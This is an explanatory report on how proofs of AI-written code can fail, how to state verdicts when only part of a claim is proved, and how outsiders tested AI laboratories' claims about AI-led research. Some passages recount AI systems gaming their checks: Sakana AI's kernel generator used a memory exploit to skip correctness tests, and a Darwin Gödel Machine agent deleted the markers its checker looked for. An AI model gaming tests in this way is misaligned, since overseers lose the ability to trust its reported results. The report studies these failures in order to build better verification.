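*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes a programmer's April 2026 test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Functions that left all data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has other proofs about its compression format.

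The programmer removed the theorems and documentation and asked a Claude agent to look for bugs, without telling it that the code had been verified. The agent used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. In about 106 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover.

One defect was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved any theorems. A 156-byte file could give the size of its data as several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

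The other defect was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number a 64-bit processor can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program may then write far more data than that and overwrite other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, so other programs with valid proofs could have had the same problem.

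### Where defects escape a proof

Defects can escape a proof in four places, and different checks find them:

| Place | Example | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete specification | Swapped fields in the SSH keys | Test against OpenSSH |
| Unverified neighbouring code | lean-zip's archive reader | Fuzzing |
| False assumption | CryptoProver's invented axioms | Manual audit |
| Faulty tool | Lean's runtime | Fuzzing |

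A specification can be too narrow even when every statement in it is true. OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, uses existing fuzzing programs as specifications. An agent proves that none of these programs crashes on an input smaller than 64 megabytes. The project covered 239 fuzzing programs in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. But Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that a fuzzing program usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order.

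Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that reads a 64-byte stream. It limits each request to 64 bytes, when it should limit it to the number of bytes remaining. A program that asks for 40 bytes twice will read up to byte 80, 16 bytes past the end. The proof still succeeds because the fuzzing program reads only once. They propose proving instead that no permitted sequence of calls can cause an error, though they acknowledge that such proofs are harder.

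Unverified code next to verified code is easier to deal with, because developers can list it and test it. CompCert's front end and the shim layers of the distributed systems are also code of this kind.

An assumption can be false because the mathematical model leaves something out. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a compiler, verified in Lean, that stored values in x18, a processor register that macOS reserves for itself. The model described the processor but not the operating system, so a correctness proof could easily have missed the mistake. The developers found it when a test program gave different results from a reference version.

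The proof checker itself can be faulty. Linux can load small programs into its kernel, and one way to keep this safe is to require a proof with each program. *Keel* (2026) reports that a 180-byte "proof" could trigger a memory error in the kernel through an existing, unverified checker. Keel is a replacement checker with its own correctness proof, but its developers still fuzz it to test the compiler and other parts that the proof assumes are correct.

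A checker can also accept a false theorem. According to Openwall (2026), in July 2026 someone published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's proof-checking core and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. Three days later, a programmer traced the false result to a bug in Lean's core. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug that made Lean 4.33.1 display a bogus proof as checked. A later version fixed that bug.

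People were bound to examine the false Collatz proof because it claimed a surprising result about a famous problem. A false proof that an agent's latest update is safe would attract much less attention. An agent that keeps trying until its gate accepts a change could also find a bug that lets false proofs through, even without looking for one. Using a second checker reduces this risk, but both checkers accepted the false Collatz proof.

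## Stating a verdict when only part has been proved

A verdict is the published statement of what verification found. It is easy to write when every proof obligation for a claim has a machine-checked proof. But developers often have to decide whether to accept a change when they have proved some obligations and only tested or assumed the others. They then have to report what the finished proofs establish without implying that the other obligations have also been proved.

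*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) is a useful model because it lists its own unproved parts. It also separates two claims about self-improvement that are easy to confuse in a verdict.

### Solving tasks faster and solving new ones

If an agent updates itself and then solves more tasks on a benchmark, it may have become better at finding solutions that its checker would always have accepted, or the update may have allowed solutions that the old rules excluded. Lu uses a small program-repair system, which runs on ordinary search algorithms and no language model, to show that these two claims need different evidence.

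The programs it repairs take eight inputs, each 0 or 1. Seven gates combine the inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one output remains. Each gate computes AND, OR or XOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The starting program uses AND everywhere, and the task is to change gates until the output is right for all 256 input combinations. A checker either accepts a candidate program or returns a combination for which the program's output is wrong.

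The old permissions let the system change only the four gates closest to the inputs, so it can build 3⁴ = 81 different programs. The new permissions cover all seven gates, which allows 3⁷ = 2,187 programs. Lu ran two search methods on every target that each set of permissions can reach, using 16 different orderings of the candidates:

| Gates the system may change | Reachable targets | Average checker calls, blind search | Average checker calls, guided search |
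|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

Blind search submits the candidates in order, so on average it gets halfway through the list. Guided search records each input on which a candidate failed and skips later candidates that would fail on it too. This cuts the average from 1,094 calls to 10.42, but both methods reach the same 2,187 targets. Guided search never skips a correct program, because a correct program gives the right output on every recorded input.

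The change in permissions has the opposite effect. It makes 2,106 more targets reachable, but guided search needs more calls on average because there are more candidates.

One of the new targets is a program that outputs 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. Lu proves that no program allowed under the old permissions can do this. When the first four inputs are 1 and the last four are 0, the gates on the right-hand side output 0, whatever they are. The final gate is AND, and the old permissions do not let anyone change it, so the program outputs 0 when it should output 1. A failed search could not have proved that no such program exists, because a better search might have found one.

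Lu defines a system's native reach as the tasks it can get accepted with its default permissions, and the closure frontier as the larger set it can get accepted with any permissions the current rules allow. In the experiment, the old default was to change a single gate, which reaches 3 targets, while the old frontier contained 81. Making all four gates editable by default would raise the native reach to 81 and leave the frontier unchanged. An announcement that the system "can now solve 27 times as many tasks" would be true of its default settings, but all of those tasks were already possible under the current rules.

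Each attempt at a task leaves a record, such as the final program. By a general theorem in the paper, which Lu describes as elementary, the new version's native reach lies within the old frontier if two conditions hold. The first is that the new checker accepts a record only for tasks on which the old checker would have accepted it. The second is that the old rules already permitted every record the new version may submit by default. Anyone who claims that an update solves a task outside the old frontier therefore has to show that one of these conditions fails for that task, and a higher benchmark score does not show that.

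The figures also need careful wording. Guided search makes about 100 times fewer calls to the checker, but Lu's count leaves out the work guided search does itself to compare candidates with the remembered inputs. The reduction in time may therefore be much smaller than the reduction in checker calls.

### An inventory of unproved statements

Lu supplies Lean proofs for part of the paper. They cover the proof about the fixed AND gate for programs of every size, for example, and the rule that guided search returns the same first solution as blind search. An inventory that comes with the code sorts the results into three groups:

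- closed statements, which Lean has checked;
- checked components, where Lean has checked part of what a result needs;
- open foundations, which the results rely on and nobody has yet formalised.

One result shows why the middle group is needed. Lean confirms exactly how many steps a simple evaluator takes to process a logical formula. The paper concludes that a whole checking procedure runs in a reasonable time, but this also depends on how long it takes to build the formula and read the inputs, which the Lean proof does not cover. The open items include the formal model of computing time and the general theorem about repeating a random check and taking a majority vote. Lu warns that compiling the Lean files successfully does not prove these items.

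The inventory contains hashes, short fingerprints calculated from the contents of the source files, so a reader can tell whether it describes the files at hand. Lu's software also lists the axioms each Lean theorem depends on and compares them with three standard Lean axioms. None of the proofs contains a placeholder, and Lu added no axioms.

A separate completeness check fails as long as any result or foundation on the list remains open. The ordinary build can therefore succeed while the completeness check fails, which means that the existing proofs are valid but do not yet cover the whole paper. Without the completeness check, readers could easily take a successful build to mean that the whole paper had been verified.

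The completeness check can only test for items that someone has listed in the inventory. Lu compiled the inventory and used OpenAI's Codex to help develop and check the proofs, and the paper reports no outside review. Other people can rerun the checks, but they still have to read the Lean statements to see whether they match the ones in the paper.

### Nine proofs out of twelve

Suppose a claim C follows from twelve obligations, O₁ to O₁₂, and a machine-checked proof establishes that it does:

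O₁ and O₂ and … and O₁₂ → C

If developers prove the first nine, they have established

O₁₀ and O₁₁ and O₁₂ → C

In words, the claim holds if the other three obligations hold. This is a theorem, and it is useful because it leaves overseers with three questions to investigate instead of twelve, but it does not establish C. If O₁₁ turns out to be false, this proof no longer supports C, though C might still be true for some other reason.

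A conditional theorem can also be empty. If its remaining conditions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) reports such a case from a project that uses AI agents to translate the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work, into Lean. An AI judge approved one translated theorem as faithful to the original, but a review of the proof found that two of the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other. To catch such cases, Mei and Douglas now replace a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and run the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory.

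The percentage of obligations proved depends on how the developers divided up the work. Nine proofs out of twelve would be reported as "75% verified". If the developers split one of the finished obligations into ten smaller ones, they would have 18 out of 21, or 86%, without having proved anything new.

Counting lines of code gives a different answer. The nine obligations might cover 4,800 of 5,000 lines, or 96%. But if the other 200 lines determine where the agent saves its files, they matter more than most of the 4,800 to a claim about where it can write. Such figures can also hide bad proofs, as CryptoProver's 97.1% did.

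Neither 75% nor 96% is a probability that the system is safe. To get one, somebody would have to estimate the probability qᵢ that each unproved obligation is false. If the trusted base is sound, then

P(C is false) ≤ q₁₀ + q₁₁ + q₁₂

If each of the three unproved obligations has a 5% chance of being false, the claim is at least 85% likely to be true. The result would be the same if the developers had proved 999 obligations out of 1,002. It depends only on the unproved obligations, so a verdict should name them.

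### How existing tools report unfinished work

Lean accepts a file that contains *sorry* in place of a proof, but it displays a warning. The gap can still go unnoticed, because a theorem whose proof looks complete may use an earlier theorem that contains a *sorry*. Lean has a command that lists everything a theorem ultimately depends on, including axioms and any use of *sorry*. The list does not show whether an axiom is reasonable.

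That judgement can matter a lot. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that the organisers of a mathematics challenge classed a Lean proof as partial if it used *sorry* or an axiom to bring in a known theorem from the field. They classed a proof that relied on extra assumptions as having major issues. Both kinds of proof are conditional, but mathematicians already have good reason to believe the condition in the first.

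In SV-COMP, an annual competition for software-verification tools, a tool answers "true" if it concludes that a program meets its specification, "false" if it finds a violation, and "unknown" otherwise. A tool scores no points for "unknown", but it loses far more for a wrong "true" than it gains for a correct one, so guessing is a poor strategy.

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, show how common the third answer can be. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 189 short Lean programs. When a program passed its tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, 50 more to prove it wrong.

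| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 29 |
| Passed the tests but proved wrong | 0 |
| Passed the tests, with no proof either way | 113 |
| Failed a test | 10 |
| Did not compile or otherwise failed | 37 |

With only two categories, a report could lead readers to assume that all 142 programs that passed were correct, or that only 29 were correct and the other 113 were faulty. Amrollahi and colleagues think most of the 113 are probably correct, as was every one they inspected, but they still treat the label as an abstention. The number also depends on the model and the number of attempts, and Anthropic has released much stronger models since.

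A tool that reports only "unknown" discards whatever it has established. Conditional model checking, which Dirk Beyer and colleagues introduced in 2012, keeps these partial results. A model checker explores the states a program can reach. When a conditional model checker runs out of time or memory, it outputs a condition under which the program is correct, such as "no loop runs more than 100 times". A second tool can take this condition as input and examine only the remaining cases. A conditional verdict has the same form as the nine proofs out of twelve.

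*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system, built by AI agents, that checks the results of automated solvers and reports each property as "certified" or "not certified". "Certified" means that the property holds for the input the system read, relative to a specification that people have reviewed and frozen, provided that everything on an attached list is sound. This list, which Philipp calls a trust manifest, includes every axiom, skipped proof and unverified component, with a reason for each. A program rejects the work if the skipped proofs in the code do not match the list. "Not certified" leaves open whether the property is true or false, because the checker may have rejected a valid certificate.

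Even the step that displays the answer needs checking. Philipp introduced errors into an earlier version of one checker to see whether its correctness proof would catch them. After he swapped two commands at the end of the program, it displayed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate, and the proof still succeeded. He then extended the proof to cover the choice of final message, but the code that prints the message is still on the list of trusted parts.

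Mei and Douglas keep separate lists for different kinds of unfinished work. Every formula in a chapter of the reference work must appear in Lean or on a list of omissions with an explanation. Every Lean statement starts as "unverified" and must pass the checks or go on a list for human review. Every theorem must have a complete proof or an entry in a file of unproved results. Agents sometimes skip work without reporting it, and these rules make skipped items easier to notice.

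Mei and Douglas's label "verified" means only that a statement passed several checks of whether it matches the original formula. In a test on 471 statements, 289 of them wrong, the checks accepted 105, of which 5 were wrong. They held back 45% of the correct statements. Mei and Douglas chose this balance because a person can clear a correct statement later but might never recheck a wrong one that has been approved.

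A proof can also cover something different from the wording of the obligation. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks mathematical arguments into small obligations and marks each as passed, refuted or inconclusive. A Lean proof counts as evidence only if another check finds that the Lean statement means the same as the original sentence. Each status applies to a single obligation, not to the whole argument.

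For a self-modifying agent, five statuses are enough to keep these cases apart:

| Status | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Machine-checked proof | The obligation holds for every permitted input if the trusted base is sound |
| Refuted | Counterexample | The obligation is false |
| Tested | Results on a stated set of cases | It held in those cases, and random sampling can limit the failure rate on similar ones |
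| Assumed | A reason for relying on it | Nothing beyond that reason |
| Open | Unfinished or failed attempts | Nothing |

An obligation that passes its tests can still be false. Lu describes a function that looks up an item by its position in a list of three and should return a default value for any position outside the list. An incomplete repair passes four tests but returns the last item for position −1. Checking all eight positions that the specification allows exposes the error.

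### Scores that credit partial proofs

Researchers often give credit for partly finished proofs, which makes sense when training an AI model. If only complete proofs earn a reward, an attempt one step short gets the same zero as a program that does not compile, so the model cannot learn from the difference.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, sort obligations into categories such as postconditions and memory safety. For each category c, they fix the number of obligations N before the model starts. If the verifier reports e failures, the category scores r = (N − e)/N, with a minimum of zero. The overall score is the weighted average

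Ω = Σ w r / Σ w

Here w is the weight of each category. Fixing N in advance prevents a model from raising its score by adding easy obligations. A complete proof earns a large bonus, and an attempt that alters the specification scores below any honest partial attempt.

The model trained with partial credit produced complete proofs for 93.5% of programs it had not seen in training, compared with 71.0% when it was trained with credit only for complete proofs. Partial credit thus worked well for training, but Ma and colleagues counted only complete proofs when they evaluated the model.

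The training score would make a poor verdict. When the task is to write both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1 and safety obligations have weight 0.5. Suppose two programs each have four postconditions and four safety obligations. The first fails only one postcondition and scores (0.75 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.83. The second fails only one safety obligation and scores (1 + 0.375)/1.5 = 0.92. The second program scores higher, even though its failure might let it overwrite other data in memory.

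The same score can also describe very different results. *PACE: Research Proving Agent for Adaptive Conjecture Exploration* (not Shawn's paper on betting gates) gives an example with four equally important obligations. Two complete proofs and two missing ones earn 50 points out of 100, and so do four half-finished proofs. The benchmark therefore also reports the share of obligations that are complete, which is 50% in the first case and 0% in the second.

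*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents translate Python programs into Lean and prove them correct. It multiplies the separate scores and takes a root, instead of averaging them, to try to keep a high score in one area from hiding a failure in another. Suppose a file compiles (1) and all its theorems have proofs (1), but the theorems barely match what the program should do (0.125). The average is 0.71, while the cube root of the product is 0.5. A zero in any area would make the whole score zero.

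OpenAI's Codex had a combined score of 0.29 on the three measures of its own work, but 0.42 on a version with five measures. The two extra measures concern the quality of the benchmark's reference solutions, so the higher score does not mean that Codex did better. VeriBench's launch page gives one of them as a "remaining sorry rate" of about 0.57, which suggests that more than half of the reference proofs have gaps. In the paper, the same measure is higher when more of the reference proofs are complete. The published scores fit that reading better, and under it the 0.57 would mean roughly the opposite of its label.

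Partial scores are most useful for comparing models or tracking progress on a fixed set of obligations. Someone deciding whether to let an agent run needs to know which obligations are missing. Vero's all-or-nothing rule is closer to what that decision requires.

### A verdict on one change

Suppose the file agent replaces its planner, the component that turns a request into a series of file operations. The agent must never write outside its workspace, a folder the company has set aside for it. Writing includes creating, changing, moving and deleting files. A separate program, the guard, checks each operation before it runs. The developers have identified twelve obligations.

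They have proved nine. These include that every write by the new planner goes through the guard, that the guard refuses any location outside the workspace, and that the twelve obligations together imply the claim. Three remain:

- **Links (tested).** A link is a file that points to another location. The guard must work out correctly where each link leads.
- **Archives (tested).** The program that unpacks compressed archives must write only to the locations that it gives the guard.
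- **Timing (assumed).** No other program changes a link after the guard has checked it and before the agent writes.

The developers tested the first two obligations on 5,000 random cases each and found no failures. If a fraction ε of cases fails, k random tests all pass with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, as Amrollahi and colleagues note. The developers can therefore state with 95% confidence that each obligation fails in fewer than about 0.06% of cases drawn in the same way.

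Even within that limit, an agent that follows 10,000 links a day could write to the wrong place almost six times a day. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 would go undetected in all 5,000 tests about 61% of the time. And if the test archives came from the company's own files, the results are little evidence of how the agent would handle an archive that an attacker has built to write outside the workspace.

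A company could publish this verdict:

> The planner update has been formally verified. 75% of safety obligations are proved, and the rest have passed testing with 99.94% reliability. The agent cannot write outside its workspace.

Most of the numbers come from real results, but the verdict is misleading. "Formally verified" implies that the whole claim was proved. The 75% is unrelated to how likely a failure is. The 99.94% comes from a statistical limit for one set of test cases but is presented as a general measure of reliability. "The rest" includes the timing obligation, which nobody tested. The last sentence states the claim without conditions.

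An accurate verdict could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Planner 42 and guard 7, identified by the hashes of the installed files |
| Claim | The agent never creates, changes, moves or deletes a file outside its workspace |
| Result | Not fully proved. The claim holds if the link, archive and timing obligations hold |
| Proved | Nine obligations, listed in an attached file with their formal statements |
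| Tested | Links and archives: no failures in 5,000 random cases each, so under 0.06% failures for each at 95% confidence, for cases like those in the company's files |
| Assumed | Timing: no other program changes links in the workspace while the agent is writing. The trusted base is in an attached list |
| Excluded | Reading files, sending data over the network, asking people to change files, the quality of the plans |
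| Checked by | The company's build server reran the proofs. The planner's developers wrote and ran the tests. Nobody has checked the timing assumption |

The exact program version matters for a proof as much as for a statistical certificate, because evidence about one program may not apply to another. The attached list should also include the proof checker's version, since a faulty version can accept a false proof. Philipp acknowledges that nobody outside his system has yet signed its manifests and tied them to the finished programs, so users of those programs cannot fully rule out a mismatch between the two.

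The verdict on a self-modifying agent also depends on its earlier versions. The guard's files are outside the workspace, so the agent cannot change the guard as long as the claim is true. If planner 42 followed a bad link and overwrote part of the guard, even a perfect planner 43 would run with a damaged guard. The verdict on planner 43 therefore has to include the conditions left unproved for planner 42, unless someone reinstalls the guard or checks its hash before planner 43 runs.

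The claim has to be specific enough for someone to find a counterexample. "The agent stays in its workspace" could be read to mean that the agent reads nothing outside it, which the developers have not tried to prove. To prevent such misunderstandings, the list of exclusions should contain whatever a reasonable reader might otherwise think the claim covers.

Assumptions need a separate entry because somebody has to keep them true. The company could satisfy the timing assumption by denying all other programs access to the workspace. If it later installs backup software that rearranges links there, the old verdict no longer supports the claim, even though the agent and its proofs haven't changed.

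The last field is necessary because the weight of a check depends on who did it. Philipp has a separate agent rebuild everything from scratch and repeat every check, and he doesn't count evidence an agent produces about its own work. Who chose the 5,000 test cases matters much more than who found the proofs, since a developer may overlook the same situations in the tests as in the code.

When the evidence is disputed, the verdict should record the dispute. Lu recommends marking a conclusion as established, as a candidate that still needs specific evidence, or as indeterminate because its premises are missing or contested. If two reviewers disagree about whether other programs can reach the workspace, the verdict should include both views until someone checks, because a vote would not settle the question.

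### Short verdicts for busy readers

The shortest version of a verdict has to be accurate by itself, because people don't read long ones. A manager who has to approve dozens of updates a day will look for one word, and a detailed table may only give the impression that someone has been careful.

It can be. The misleading verdict above has 26 words, and so does this one:

> Planner 42 stays inside its workspace if links resolve correctly, archives unpack correctly and no other program changes a link during a write. The first two conditions have been tested but not proved, and the third is assumed.

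A short verdict can leave out the nine proved obligations because they need no action from the reader. Leaving out the unproved ones would remove the information that matters for the decision. If even a sentence is too long, "conditional" is a better label than "verified", as long as it links to the conditions.

Software can read much of the rest. An acceptance gate could refuse any update with a refuted or open obligation, as Lu's completeness check fails while anything is open. It could also compare each verdict with the previous one and show a person only what has changed. If planner 43 has the same three conditions as planner 42, the manager needs to look again only if the circumstances behind them have changed, but a fourth condition would require a decision.

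AI agents can also shorten the list for human review, but their work must then be checked too. Mei and Douglas use auditor agents to correct simple mistakes, such as a wrong sign, and to prepare the harder cases for an expert. Every correction goes through the original checks again, and no agent can override a failed check. Without such rules, an agent could shorten the list by removing the entries that most need attention.

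Some lists of assumptions will still be too long for a manager to assess. CryptoProver's final proof depends on 48 axioms, and a large system might depend on thousands of assumptions. Developers can group related assumptions, have specialists review each group, or prove more of the assumptions. If some still haven't been reviewed, the verdict should state how many.

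## What AI laboratories claim about AI building AI, and what outsiders have checked

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make some of the code behind AI models 10 to 100 times faster. The company corrected the claim within days, after readers ran the code themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI made much broader claims about AI-led research in 2026, but these rest mainly on internal records that outsiders cannot inspect.

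### How readers caught a false speed-up

AI models train on graphics processors, which run small programs called kernels. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing them. Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer used a language model to translate code from PyTorch, a common library for building AI models, into CUDA kernels, and then searched for faster versions. Sakana AI claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over plain PyTorch, based on its own tests (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange called the published collection of kernels "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

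"Verified" here meant tested, not proved. Sakana AI's evaluation software was supposed to check that each kernel gave the right output before crediting it with a speed-up.

Readers who tried the kernels got different results. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* describes one user who measured a threefold slowdown, and quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who found a subtle mistake in Sakana AI's code. In a statement of 22 February, reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), the company thanked a reader called main_horse for helping to identify the problem. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation software that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. This can happen if, for example, the evaluator computes the right answer first and leaves it in memory, where a kernel can copy it instead of calculating it. In his newsletter *Import AI 401*, Clark (2025) compared this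 to a student marking their own homework.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 got its perfect score in a similar way, by removing the markers that a checking function looked for. The developers found that fault themselves but missed this one, and the correction came quickly only because they had published the kernels for anyone to run.

Sakana AI later introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* acknowledges that existing kernel benchmarks have loopholes and test too narrow a range of conditions. The new system uses language models to filter out incorrect kernels, so its results still depend on tests. Sakana AI measured the 2025 speed-ups itself, and outside measurements did not confirm them.

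### What the laboratories' figures count

The table lists the main figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published about AI's part in their own research. The first five come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, and the sixth comes from the company's R&D Automation Index. The last comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026.

| Figure | What it counts | Who or what judged it |
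|---|---|---|
| Over 80% (May) | Lines of code merged into Anthropic's codebase that it can attribute to Claude | Anthropic's attribution software |
| 8 times | Lines merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Anthropic's code records |
| 4 times (March) | Researchers' output with the model Claude Mythos Preview, against output with no AI | 130 employees (median estimate) |
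| 76% (May) | Successful sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks | Claude |
| 52 times (April) | Speed-up of code that trains a small model | Anthropic's own timing test |
| 26% (August) | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic's own models |
| 3.1 (August) | Agents' running time, in 8-hour days, per day of human work | OpenAI's usage records |

The laboratories measured all seven figures themselves. None of the figures has a formal proof, and it is hard to see how one could, because nobody has written a specification for research progress.

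The 80% figure is probably a conservative estimate of Claude's share of the code merged into production. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. The software that attributes lines to Claude misses some, and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically. The figure doesn't measure who decided what the code should do or whether it improved the next model.

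Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code per engineer has an unclear baseline. The opening of the post compares current output with 2021–2025, while the main text compares it with 2024. The difference matters because output had already begun to climb in 2025. Anthropic also says the figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, used standard economic models to work out what the eightfold rise would imply. If each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, coding agents alone would have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa says that the assumptions and conclusion are his own opinion, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The condition about quality is also in doubt.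 Many Anthropic employees believe that Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and is now about equal, but Anthropic reports no full consensus.

### Surveys, trials and AI judges

Anthropic thinks its employees' estimate of a fourfold gain is somewhat too high. The employees may not have thought carefully about the survey question, and earlier research by METR found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

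METR had already criticised a different staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. In a review of the report's section on automated research, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* limits these findings to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they do not apply to Mythos Preview.

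Randomised trials, in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it, are normally better evidence than surveys, but METR (2026) now considers its own trials unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so selection bias probably made the measured gain too small. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

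Anthropic's other measurements, including the 76% success rate, rely on Claude as a judge. In another, the company tested whether Claude could choose a better next research step than a person. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. Another instance of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

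Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so these percentages do not mean that Claude usually makes better research decisions. In a second set of 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models faced the same moments. But the judge's verdicts are still a proxy, and nobody tried the alternative steps to see where they would have led.

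The 52-fold speed-up comes from a task much like the AI CUDA Engineer's. Claude has to make a small model's training code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold one. The company warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is and that real training would not speed up by this much. Its post does not describe any safeguard against a model exploiting the checks, which is what happened at Sakana AI.

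The R&D Automation Index is a stronger claim than the share of merged code because it is about who leads the research. To interpret its 26%, an overseer would need to know what counts as leading, how Anthropic divides research into pieces, and how often its models' ratings agree with those of people who know the work.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its official report on that model, finds no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. This is compatible with the 26% figure. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so the whole would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Anthropic describes the same effect in its own work, where Claude now writes so much of the code that human review has become a bottleneck.

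### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, "according to our measurements." OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate and no limit on how much help the system may receive, so a system that completed one such task in ten, with frequent corrections, could arguably meet it.

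For the accompanying data, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. The data exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The agents were therefore far from working alone, which is consistent with the claim, since an intern also works under direction.

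eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many people they could replace. It does not mean that agents add the output of three researchers for each human one, because an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments each in August, but the company had far more computing power than in early 2025, so the agents may not have caused the whole increase.

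OpenAI acknowledges most of this. It expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, reports that agents do very little high-level planning, and calls its methods preliminary. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist published a separate post at the same time, calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI measured the usage figures itself, but the intern milestone is closer to an assertion, because OpenAI has published no test that the system had to pass.

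Even less evidence supports another of OpenAI's claims. In July the company advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that the 81-page system card for these models does not mention Sol's contribution.

### Two research questions and two rejections

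Most tests of AI research give agents a number to improve, but researchers often have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Anthropic reports one success on a problem it describes as open-ended. It asked agents to investigate whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

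Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and how to score it, and that the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Kirgis and colleagues classify what appears to be the same experiment as an automatically scored task, because the agents could keep trying whatever raised the score.

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a test without such a score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model learned from. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for graphics processors to write a paper on each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference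 submissions.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had formed hypotheses much like the original researchers' first ideas, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. In the personas project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but stopped after five hours, having tried one. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

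The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, so the papers described their evidence more accurately, but the evidence was still weak.

The engineering went much better. The agents repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault, a known bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results.

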